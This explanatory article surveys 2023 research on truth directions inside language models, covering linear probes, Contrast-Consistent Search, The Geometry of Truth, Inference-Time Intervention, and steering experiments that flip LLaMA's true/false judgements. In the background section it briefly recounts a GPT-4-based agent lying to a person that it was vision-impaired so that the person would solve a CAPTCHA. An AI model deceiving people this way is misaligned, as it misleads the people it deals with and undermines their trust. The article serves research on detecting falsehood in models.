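# Truth directions in language models and Inference-Time Intervention: the 2023 findings from MIT and Harvard and what became of them

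## Background: looking for truth inside a language model

A truth direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers along which true statements separate from false ones. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) shifted a model's internal numbers along such directions while it answered questions, and the answers scored as more truthful on a standard test. A few months later, Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that simple true and false statements fall on opposite sides of a straight boundary inside LLaMA-2, a family of models from Meta.

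### From text to activations

The models in both papers are transformers, the design behind the GPT and LLaMA series. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use the example "Mike Trout plays for the", which has five tokens and so becomes five vectors. These pass through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model updates each vector using its current value and the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector at "plays" can therefore take in information from "Mike" and "Trout" but not from "for". After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for each possible next token. In this example, "Angels" might get the highest probability.

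Because information flows only from earlier words to later ones, the vector at "The" in "The earth is round" cannot carry anything about whether the sentence is true. If the model computes this at all, the result has to be in the vector at "round" or at the full stop, so researchers usually take their readings there.

Each layer reads the vector and adds its result to it, rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. They compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Part of each layer consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one token's position to another. Each head independently adds its own vector to the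 stream. A head typically works with 64 or 128 numbers, while the stream in a large model can have tens of thousands.

An activation is the list of numbers at one such spot, for a given layer and token. Marks and Tegmark used activations from the residual stream, while Li and colleagues used those from individual attention heads.

### What a linear probe finds

Researchers usually use a linear probe to find out what these numbers encode. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for studying the middle layers of neural networks. A researcher runs labelled examples through the model, saves the activations from one spot, and trains a small separate classifier to predict the label from those activations alone, without changing the model. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the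 results. A high total means "true" and a low total means "false".

Suppose a model had activations of only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and four statements produced these:

| Statement | Label | Activation (*a*, *b*) | Score 2*a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 1) | 5 |
| Paris is in Peru | false | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (6, 4) | 8 |
| Lima is in France | false | (4, 5) | 3 |

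Neither *a* nor *b* alone separates the true statements from the false ones. For example, the false claim about Lima has a larger *a* than the true claim about Paris. The weighted sum 2*a* − *b* does separate them, with a cut-off at 4. Its weights form the vector (2, −1), which can be drawn as an arrow pointing two steps right and one step down. The sum measures how far along that arrow each statement's point lies, which is why the vector is called a "direction".

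In this toy case, subtracting the average false activation, (2.5, 3.5), from the average true one, (4.5, 2.5), gives the same arrow. Adding that arrow to the activation for "Paris is in Peru" gives (3, 1), the activation for "Paris is in France". So the same arrow could be used both to detect truth and to change what the model computes next. Real activations are much less tidy, and different methods of finding the direction give different arrows.

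The idea that meanings lie along directions is older than either paper. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its prominence to a 2013 finding about word vectors, that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, is false, because researchers have found models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many examples support the weak form, that some features are directions, but an example for gender doesn't show that truth is also a direction, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

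A probe's accuracy also depends heavily on how one defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at reading off whether a disc was black or white, but reached 99% when researchers asked for "mine" or "yours" instead.

Even a perfectly accurate probe can extract information that plays no part in what the model goes on to write. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his tips. The forecasts are good and rest entirely on the uncle's advice, but he does not believe them or trade on them. To show that the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output.

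### Why look inside at all

Language models give some false answers because they have not learned a task well enough. Asked for 1241 × 123, for example, GPT-3 gave 14812 (the answer is 152,643). *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes these errors from imitative falsehoods, which a model produces because people often write them. As a model learns human text better, it makes fewer errors of the first kind but can produce more imitative falsehoods. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

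Generating one token at a time can also lead a model to state falsehoods. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence beginning "Pluto is the smallest". A model is likely to produce this opening because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences start that way, and GPT-4 completed it with a falsehood. Marks and Tegmark give a more worrying example, in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be a vision-impaired human, after writing in its private scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot.

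In cases like these, the activations may carry information that the statement is false even though the output does not show it. Li and colleagues tried to measure this gap on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built by Lin and colleagues. A probe inside the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was about 40 percentage points more accurate at telling true answers from false ones than the model was at producing true ones. The comparison favors the probe, because guessing gets half of a true-or-false task right and there is no similar baseline for writing an answer. Still, if even part of the gap is real, reading the activations could reveal errors that reading the text would miss.

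### Early truth probes, and the trouble with "not"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a probe that never needed a human to label anything as true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes a yes-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the activation for each version and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations or all the "No" activations, so that the answer word itself should stop standing out. It then trains a linear probe to assign each version a probability of being true, *p*(yes) and *p*(no), by making the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

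- consistency: (*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no)))²
- confidence: (the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no))²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the confidence penalty discourages this. The total penalty is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. Because CCS is trained without labels, it doesn't identify which of its two sides is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever reading was more accurate, so its accuracy could never fall below 50%.

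Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, reached 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. A more suggestive experiment put several wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the hoped-for pattern, but it rests on one model because the misleading questions had little effect on most of the others.

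Azaria and Mitchell, who first posted their paper in April 2023, did use labels. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts), trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. Giving OPT a few worked examples and asking it directly whether each statement was true yielded about 54%. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so its success shows that the information can be recovered, but not whether it lies along a line.

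At the end of June 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann challenged both methods. They rebuilt them on a larger LLaMA model and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A classifier of Azaria and Mitchell's type scored 82.6% on scientific facts but 40.8% on their negations, which is worse than chance. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised the score on negations to only 53% to 60%, depending on the layer.

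CCS did no better, at 50–57%. In the last layer the probe gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.97 and sentences with one 0.04. It had satisfied both penalties by learning to spot the "not". (Levinstein and Herrmann paired sentences with their negations, where Burns and colleagues had mostly used longer prompts with contrasting answers, so this was not quite the original test.)

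A score below chance suggests that the classifier had picked up a property that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Researchers later found a geometric explanation for this pattern. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded more broadly that labels alone cannot ensure that a probe finds truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on any dataset that people can label with confidence.

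### Two papers, two meanings of truth

Kenneth Li, Oam Patel, Fernanda Viégas, Hanspeter Pfister and Martin Wattenberg, all at Harvard, released *Inference-Time Intervention* in June 2023 and published it that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The method, ITI, steers selected attention heads as the model generates text. Samuel Marks of Northeastern University and Max Tegmark of MIT released *The Geometry of Truth* in October 2023 and published it at the first Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2024. Marks and Tegmark were aware of the negation failures and called the existing evidence from probes "controversial". In an earlier abstract, they presented evidence that "language models" represent truth linearly; in the later one, they narrowed the claim slightly by adding "at sufficient scale".

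Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean the factuality of simple, uncontroversial statements. For example, "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" is true and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false. Their definition excludes answers to questions, so "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. It also excludes insincere opinions and any falsehoods that a model produces because the user asked for a wrong answer.

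Li and colleagues took their notion of truth from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to draw out false answers that some people would give ("Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?"). They discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437, then wrote 380 more without that check. Each question has several true and false reference answers, which Li and colleagues turned into 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs to train their probes.

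The standard is literal truth about the world, but any answer that asserts nothing false counts as truthful. This includes "No comment", so a model that never answered anything would score 100% on truthfulness. The main score therefore multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. In 2021 the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that larger models no longer tend to do worse.

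The TruthfulQA update was a response to a flaw in the multiple-choice version. *Gaming TruthfulQA*, by the researcher Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), had shown that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on that version without seeing the questions. Models scored about the same on the repaired version, so they had probably not been exploiting the flaw. The flaw doesn't affect the free-text version, which has no answer options to compare.

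The two definitions differ in ways that matter for a probe. Li and colleagues count "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, while Marks and Tegmark do not count it as a factual statement at all. The bigger difference concerns popular belief. Almost everyone with a view on whether Denver is in Vietnam is right, so Marks and Tegmark's statements cannot distinguish a direction for "true" from a direction for "widely believed", as they acknowledge. TruthfulQA consists largely of questions to which a widely believed answer is false.

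## How Marks and Tegmark made the separation of true and false visible

Earlier studies of truth in language models disagreed partly because of the sentences they used. In a discussion hosted by Arize AI, Marks cited "The earth avoids the sun" and "Footballs are spherical" from older datasets. Someone had apparently marked the second false with American football in mind. If a probe fails on a sentence like that, the model may have no representation of truth, may not have learned the fact, or may have encoded a different meaning from the one the labeller had in mind. Marks and Tegmark therefore wrote statements so plain that the models had very likely learned whether they were true, then varied the topic and grammar in controlled steps.

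### Twelve datasets

| Dataset | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. (false) | 1,496 |
| neg_cities | The city of Fort Worth is not in the United States. (false) | 1,496 |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". (false) | 354 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". (true) | 354 |
| larger_than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (false) | 1,980 |
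| smaller_than | Fifty-one is smaller than ninety-nine. (true) | 1,980 |
| cities_cities_conj | It is the case both that … and that … | 1,500 |
| cities_cities_disj | It is the case either that … or that … | 1,500 |
| companies_true_false | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. (true) | 1,200 |
| common_claim_true_false | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. (true) | 4,450 |
| counterfact_true_false | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. (true) | 31,960 |
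| likely | Nonfactual text with a probable or improbable last token | 10,000 |

For their statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark used cities with more than 500,000 people, leaving out city-states and any city that shared its name with another. Each city appears once with the right country and once with a wrong one, drawn in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Without this step, sentences ending in "China" would have been true more often than not, and a probe could have scored well by reading the last word. The screening for controversy wasn't perfect, since one of their examples of a true statement puts Sevastopol in Ukraine, and Russia has claimed it since 2014.

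The translations and number comparisons cover different topics. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted words with more than one acceptable meaning. The numbers run only from fifty-one to ninety-nine, skipping multiples of ten, to make the plots clearer. The first-generation LLaMA-13B represents the size of numbers along a line, with a much wider gap between one and ten than between fifty and sixty, so differences in size would have dominated the plots if small numbers had been included.

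The negations, conjunctions ("both … and") and disjunctions ("either … or") change the grammar but keep the same facts. Each half of a conjunction is true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, independently of the other half. Half of the conjunctions are therefore true, and a model can't guess whether one half is true from the other. Each half of a disjunction is true about 29% of the time, so half of the disjunctions are also true.

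Marks worried that people who build their own datasets can trick themselves, so the project also used three messier ones from other researchers. These were company statements from Azaria and Mitchell, common claims that GPT-3 generated and people labelled, and CounterFact, a large collection of factual recall statements. Some of the statements are awkward to judge. For example, the common claim "Contrary to popular belief, the platypuses are not venomous" is false about platypuses but also makes a claim about what people believe.

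### Separating truth from probability

A model trained to predict text might sort statements by how probable they are instead of by whether they are true. For affirmative sentences, the two are nearly the same. Marks and Tegmark measured the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to each statement, which is the logarithm of its chance of producing exactly that text. Log probability correlates with truth at r = .85 in the cities dataset and r = .95 in the Spanish translations dataset. On this scale, 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no linear relationship and −1 is a perfect opposite. A clean split in either dataset could therefore be a split between probable and improbable text.

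Inserting "not" reverses the relationship between probability and truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns the highest probability to France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation falls to −.63 for negated cities and −.89 for negated translations. A direction that tracked only probability would therefore tend to separate true affirmative statements from true negated ones. If both fall on the same side, the direction is probably tracking something else.

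The "likely" dataset addresses the same problem with text that makes no factual claim. LLaMA-13B wrote passages of up to 100 tokens, and Marks and Tegmark ended each with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A probe trained on these passages can learn about probability but not facts, so it is a useful comparison for probes trained on true and false statements.

### Where in the model to look

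LLaMA-2-13B has 40 layers, so even a short sentence produces hundreds of activations that might encode whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark narrowed these down with a patching experiment, in which they copied activations from one run of the model into another.

1. They wrote a prompt with two solved examples, one about Tokyo being in Japan (TRUE) and one about Hanoi being in Poland (FALSE). It ends "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", which the model should complete with FALSE.
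2. They made a copy with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", so that the correct completion became TRUE. They ran the model on this copy and saved the residual stream activation at every token and layer.
3. They ran the Chicago prompt again, but at one token in one layer they replaced the activation with the saved one from the Toronto run. The model carried on computing from there.
4. They recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), then repeated the run with a different token or layer.

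Suppose the model normally gives TRUE a probability of 0.1 and FALSE 0.8, for a score of about −2.1. If a swap reverses the two probabilities, the score rises to +2.1, which shows that the activation at that spot matters to the answer. If the score does not change, the spot carries either nothing relevant or information the model can also get elsewhere.

Swaps had a large effect in three groups of activations. Marks and Tegmark's group (a) is over the city's name. It probably represents the city, so swapping it is much like changing the name in the prompt. Group (c) is at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. When Marks and Tegmark converted these activations directly into output tokens, the top results were words such as "true" and "TRUE", so this group holds the answer.

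Group (b) covers the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Both prompts have "Canada" and a full stop in those positions, so any difference between the two runs there must have come from the city's name earlier in the sentence. Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that this group stores whether the statement is true, because it sits where the statement is complete and changing it changes the answer. They note that Curt Tigges and colleagues, studying how models represent sentiment, had also found that models store information about a clause at the punctuation that ends it.

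The experiment shows where the relevant information is but not what it is, because a swap replaces the whole activation. If the activation at the full stop encoded that the city was Toronto, and later layers compared that with "Canada", the swap would also raise the score for TRUE. To distinguish this from a representation of truth, researchers have to change only the supposed truth component, as Marks and Tegmark later did by adding a single direction to the activations.

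Reading at the full stop also helps keep statements from being grouped by their last word. When Marks and Tegmark took activations from that word instead, the plots sometimes put all statements ending in "China" together, whether true or false. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured a similar effect in pairs of sentences that differ only in their answer word. With a full stop at the end, the last token is identical in both sentences, so before the first layer has computed anything, a classifier cannot tell them apart and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the AUROC averaged 0.534 across six models. That difference is small, but dropping the full stop also made truth look much more one-dimensional than it was, because the answer words themselves differ along a single direction.

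### What the plots show

Each activation in LLaMA-2-13B is a list of 5,120 numbers, too many to plot directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations are most spread out, called the first principal component, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting each activation by its position along the first two components gives the two-dimensional chart that preserves the most spread.

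PCA doesn't use the true and false labels. Researchers color the points by label afterwards, so a clean split between the colors means that truth, or something closely tied to it, is among the largest differences in the data. Marks chose PCA as the simplest method that preserves straight-line structure, and its simplicity gives researchers few ways to fool themselves.

In the earlier example of four made-up activations for Paris and Lima, PCA finds the topic first and truth second. After subtracting the average, the direction of greatest spread is roughly (0.78, 0.63), which separates the two Paris statements from the two Lima statements. The second component, (0.63, −0.78), gives the true statements scores of 1.24 and 0.79 and the false ones −0.79 and −1.24. Truth comes second because the activations vary more with topic. With a third or fourth source of variation, truth might not have shown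 up in the chart at all. This is why Marks and Tegmark kept each dataset to one template and one topic.

For the plots, Marks and Tegmark gave the model each statement alone, without the two solved examples, so the input contained no cue to judge whether the statement was true. For LLaMA-2-13B, they used the layer 15 activation at the full stop. In both the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements in the curated datasets form visibly separate groups in the top two principal components. The separation emerges rapidly in the early-middle layers, and a little later for conjunctions than for simple statements.

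In the first version of the paper, Marks and Tegmark also checked how much information about truth the charts left out. They discarded the top few components, trained a probe on the ones that followed, and found almost no information about truth that a linear probe could use. In these datasets, then, truth is a strong enough signal to find without a trained classifier, partly because the statements were designed to differ in little else.

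Each dataset could split along a different direction, so separation within each one does not establish a single truth direction. To check, Marks and Tegmark plotted other datasets on the components they had found for cities. In the 13B model, the first component for cities also separates true from false statements in the translations, the number comparisons, the common claims and CounterFact. Knowing where cities are should not help determine whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-four, so this is better evidence for a shared feature than any of the separate plots.

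Other pairs of datasets are poorly aligned. In the 13B model, larger_than and smaller_than each separate into true and false statements, but in opposite directions. A feature such as "the first number is bigger" would produce this pattern, because it holds for true "larger than" statements and false "smaller than" ones. In the 70B model, the two datasets separate along a common direction.

### How cities and their negations rotate into line

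In the 13B model, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negated versions at layer 6. The two directions are at right angles by layers 11 and 12, and they point the same way at layer 15.

Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features. One is truth, and the other might be "close association", which is high when a sentence mentions things that belong together, such as Beijing and China. Association is high in true affirmative statements, and also in false negated ones such as "Beijing is not in China", which still mentions both places.

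Suppose that truth shifts an activation by *t* along one axis and association shifts it by *a* along another at right angles. The average positions are then:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| cities | (*t*, *a*) | (−*t*, −*a*) |
| neg_cities | (*t*, −*a*) | (−*t*, *a*) |

The line from false to true is (2*t*, 2*a*) for cities and (2*t*, −2*a*) for their negations. The cosine of the angle between these lines is (*t*² − *a*²) / (*t*² + *a*²). If the model represents only association, *t* is zero and the cosine is −1, so the lines point in opposite directions. When the two features are equally strong, the cosine is 0 and the lines are at right angles. As truth grows stronger relative to association, the cosine approaches 1 and the lines come closer to pointing the same way. This change in relative strength can produce the whole rotation without either feature changing direction.

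The same arithmetic explains why some probes scored below chance on negated sentences in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two features, and if association is the larger part, the probe gets negations backwards. A possible remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated statements, so that association no longer predicts the label.

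Marks considered two other explanations for axes at right angles. A model might have separate truth directions for different kinds of statement, or it might have no truth direction, only features that happen to match truth in narrow datasets. The alignment at layer 15 counts against both, at least for simple sentences about cities. The choice of layer therefore affects how strong the evidence for a shared truth direction looks. The paper's main plot of cities with their negations uses layer 12, where the axes are at right angles, while most of its other 13B plots use layer 15.

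### Does the structure emerge with scale?

From these results, Marks and Tegmark hypothesize that models represent increasingly abstract features as they get larger, and perhaps also from layer to layer within a single model. In their account, small models represent surface details of the text. Mid-sized models represent features such as "close association" or "accurate factual recall", which match truth on some datasets but not others. Large models represent something closer to truth in general.

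The evidence for the claim about size comes from LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and is clearest in the combined plot of larger_than and smaller_than. In the 7B model, the statements cluster by surface features such as whether they contain the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separate along opposed directions in the two datasets, and in the 70B model they separate along a common direction. These results fit the claim, but they cover only three models, all from one family.

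The 7B result is also weaker than it looks. *How well do truth probes generalise*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2024, mainly used the chat version of the 13B model, but its author had first tried some of the experiments on 7B and got very different results. The author called the 7B plot "familiar (and bizarre)". Marks replied that the 7B model's larger_than and smaller_than statements looked similar to the 13B model's when plotted separately, and that only the combined plot looked strange. So the smaller model may well have represented something tied to truth in each dataset, with surface features varying more once the two were pooled. PCA ranks features by how much they vary, so a feature missing from the top two components can still be in the model.

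Later work on small models supports the idea about depth more than the idea about size. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, reused the cities and neg_cities datasets in four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on cities got the negations almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10, then classified them well from the middle layers on. Probes also generalized well between plain statements, negations and conjunctions in all four models, including the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Vicidomini found both patterns in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. At layer 14, a direction taken from affirmative statements scored an AUROC of 0.079 on negated ones, while a direction that combined both kinds scored 0.954.

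A model therefore doesn't need 70 billion parameters, or even 7 billion, to have a direction that works for both a statement and its negation. Size may still matter among models trained in the same way, since these newer models differ from LLaMA-2 in many ways besides size. Vicidomini also gives a reason to be careful with trends drawn from a handful of models. Across four models, one effect in the layers after those where truth is easiest to read seemed to depend on scale, but it no longer followed parameter count once Vicidomini had measured ten.

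The largest LLaMA-2 model also only partly fits the account of where truth is stored. In the patching experiments, the 7B and 13B models gathered information at the closing punctuation for both cities and translations, but the 70B model did so only for cities. Yet true and false translations separate clearly in the 70B plots. Truth can evidently be visible in a model's activations even where patching finds no sign that the answer depends on them, so the plots alone don't show what the model uses.

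The simplicity of the statements made the plots readable, but it also limits the hypothesis because it leaves open how abstract the feature is. A feature for "correctly recalled fact" that also handled "not" would explain much of what the city and translation plots show. Marks wrote in the LessWrong discussion that in the 13B model, probes seemed to transfer better among datasets of recalled facts than between those and the number comparisons. The disjunctions had never worked well with the other datasets, and Marks did not know why. When Poulis and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B statements that required counting how many of five cities were in a given country, the true and false statements were almost indistinguishable in their plots. The truth direction accounted for 17% of the variation in the activations at layer 25 for plain statements about a single city, but only about 1% for the counting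 statements.

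## Extracting the direction and testing it: difference in means, transfer and causal flips

The plots show true and false statements separating, but researchers need a vector that they can use to classify new sentences or add to a running model's activations. Marks and Tegmark compared several ways of computing one from labelled activations. The methods classified new statements about equally well, but their vectors differed greatly in how much they changed the model's answers.

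### Why a good classifier can miss the feature

Researchers commonly fit linear probes by logistic regression, which uses each activation *x* to estimate the probability that the statement is true, σ(*w*ᵀ*x* + *b*). Here *w*ᵀ*x* is a weighted sum like the one in the Paris and Lima example, *b* is a constant that sets the cut-off, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The method adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Because *w* is chosen only to predict the labels well, it may not point along the feature that the model uses.

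Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. True and false statements both vary in the unrelated feature, and this variation also moves their activations along the truth direction, which makes the two groups harder to separate. Logistic regression corrects for this by tilting *w* until the unrelated feature no longer affects the score. The tilted *w* classifies better but no longer points along the truth direction. Directions that aren't at right angles may be typical, because a model that represents more features than its activations have dimensions can't keep them all at right angles.

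Marks and Tegmark's alternative, the mass-mean probe, needs no fitting. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average activation of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with *p*(*x*) = σ(θᵀ*x*)

If an unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements, subtracting the two means cancels it out, and the resulting vector θ points along truth. Li and colleagues had already used this difference in means to steer LLaMA.

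For classification, though, the tilt is useful. When the test statements come from the same source as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark put it back:

*p*(*x*) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹*x*)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. They compute it after subtracting μ⁺ from the true activations and μ⁻ from the false ones, so it describes only the variation within each group.

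For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, and the average true activation is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0). Let an unrelated feature with variance 1 push activations along (1, 1), and let independent noise, also with variance 1, push them along the first axis. Then Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], its inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], and the corrected direction is Σ⁻¹θ = (2, −2). This direction is at right angles to (1, 1), since 2 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 0, so the unrelated feature has no effect on the corrected score.

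A false statement with two units of the unrelated feature and no noise has the activation (−1, 0) + (2, 2) = (1, 2). Its plain score is 2 × 1 = 2, which wrongly indicates "true", while its corrected score is 2 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −2, which indicates "false". If the feature and the noise follow bell curves, the plain direction classifies about 76% of statements correctly and the corrected one about 84%.

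Statisticians have known the corrected form since 1936 as linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark prove that when true and false activations follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression also finds a multiple of Σ⁻¹θ. In that case the two methods have the same information and the same answer, and the only remaining question is whether to apply Σ⁻¹. (For similar reasons, some later comparisons between truth probes weight the angle between them by the covariance.)

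The plain vector is better for changing an activation. Adding (2, 0) to the average false activation gives exactly the average true one. A step of (1, −1), which lies along (2, −2), changes the corrected probe's output by the same amount. But (1, −1) equals (2, 0) − (1, 1), so this step moves the activation the full distance along truth and also removes one unit of the unrelated feature, which may have side effects later in the model.

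To stop every linear classifier from telling true from false by removing a single direction, researchers have to remove the mean difference, θ. This gives the two groups the same average, and a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues shows that the best linear predictor can then do no better than a constant guess. Removing the logistic regression direction instead generally leaves a difference between the averages that a new probe could find.

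### Do probes work on topics they never saw?

Accuracy on the training statements is almost useless for judging a probe here. The cities dataset has 1,496 statements, while each activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 numbers, so some weighted sum of those numbers will almost always reproduce any set of labels, including random ones. Accuracy on cities held back from training is more informative, but a probe could still score well by using something peculiar to sentences about cities.

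Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on a narrow dataset and tested them on all the others. They used five training sets:

- cities
- cities together with their negations
- larger_than
- larger_than together with smaller_than
- likely, which makes no factual claims

"The Geometry of Truth" compared logistic regression, mass-mean probing and CCS in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. CCS needs pairs of statements with opposite truth values, so it could use only the training sets that contained such pairs.

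Adding the opposites generally improved transfer, as the account of truth and "close association" predicts, even though the negated sentences contain no new geography.

In the most striking case of transfer, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations with over 95% accuracy in the 13B and 70B models. The training sentences contain no Spanish or vocabulary facts, and a feature such as "the first number is bigger" doesn't apply to a sentence about the word *silla*. Transfer from cities to translations is easier to explain without a shared feature, because both of those datasets involve recalling which two things go together.

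Probes trained on "likely", whose labels record how probable the text is, classified true and false statements poorly. If the shared feature were simply text probability, these probes should have found it most easily.

The probes might still transfer only because statements in different datasets share wording that happens to correlate with truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this by training a classifier only on short word sequences and testing it on the same transfers. On two of them, the classifier scored well below chance because the cues it had learned were associated with the opposite label in the new dataset. The mass-mean probes for the 13B and 70B models scored substantially above chance on these two transfers. Relying on surface wording would have lowered their accuracy there, so it cannot explain their success.

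The choice of method mattered little here, as mass-mean probes generalized about as well as the others. For all of them, many training sets did not determine where along the direction to put the cut-off between true and false, and the first version of the paper left that problem to future work. Even when a direction ranks statements on a new topic correctly, a cut-off from the old topic can label most of them "true".

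### Flipping the model's answer

Good transfer shows that the information is present in a consistent form, but the model might still not use it. Marks and Tegmark tested whether the direction affects the model's output, using the hidden states that their patching experiment had identified at the end of the statement.

1. They gave the model a few solved examples, then a statement from the Spanish translations dataset followed by "This statement is:". None of the directions came from translations, so this was also a test of transfer.
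2. They measured *PD* = *P*(TRUE) − *P*(FALSE), the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, and averaged it over the true statements (*PD*⁺) and over the false ones (*PD*⁻).
3. For each false statement, they ran the model again and added θ to the residual stream at the statement's last word and closing punctuation, in the group of layers that patching had identified.
4. They averaged the new gap over the false statements (*PD*⁻\*) and calculated the normalized indirect effect:

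NIE = (*PD*⁻\* − *PD*⁻) / (*PD*⁺ − *PD*⁻)

Suppose the average gap is −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones. If adding θ moves the false statements to +0.42, the NIE is (0.42 + 0.6) / 1.2 = 0.85. On average, the model now labels false statements true, with nearly the confidence it has for true statements. An NIE of 0 would mean no change, and an NIE above 1 would mean that the altered false statements had a higher average gap than the true ones. To make the model label true statements false, the researchers subtracted θ and swapped the two groups in the formula.

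The first version of the paper, from October 2023, reports the test for two models with 13 billion parameters:

| Training data | Method | LLaMA-2-13B, false→true | LLaMA-2-13B, true→false | LLaMA-13B, false→true | LLaMA-13B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | logistic regression | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| cities | mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| cities + neg_cities | logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
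| cities + neg_cities | mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| cities + neg_cities | CCS | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| likely | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| likely | mass-mean | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

In every column, the mass-mean direction had a larger effect than the other directions from the same data. For LLaMA-2-13B, with directions from cities alone, its effect was more than three times that of logistic regression. Adding the negations increased the effect of both methods in every column. In the strongest case, subtracting the direction changed LLaMA-13B's answer from TRUE with 77% probability, on average, to FALSE with 92%.

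The version published in 2024 covers LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. It gives the same 0.85 for making the 13B model treat false statements as true, using the mass-mean direction from statements about cities and their negations. Mass-mean directions again had a large advantage in the 13B model, but only a modest one in the 70B model, where the other methods' directions also flipped answers effectively. The claim that mean differences are "more causally implicated" therefore rests mainly on results from 13B models.

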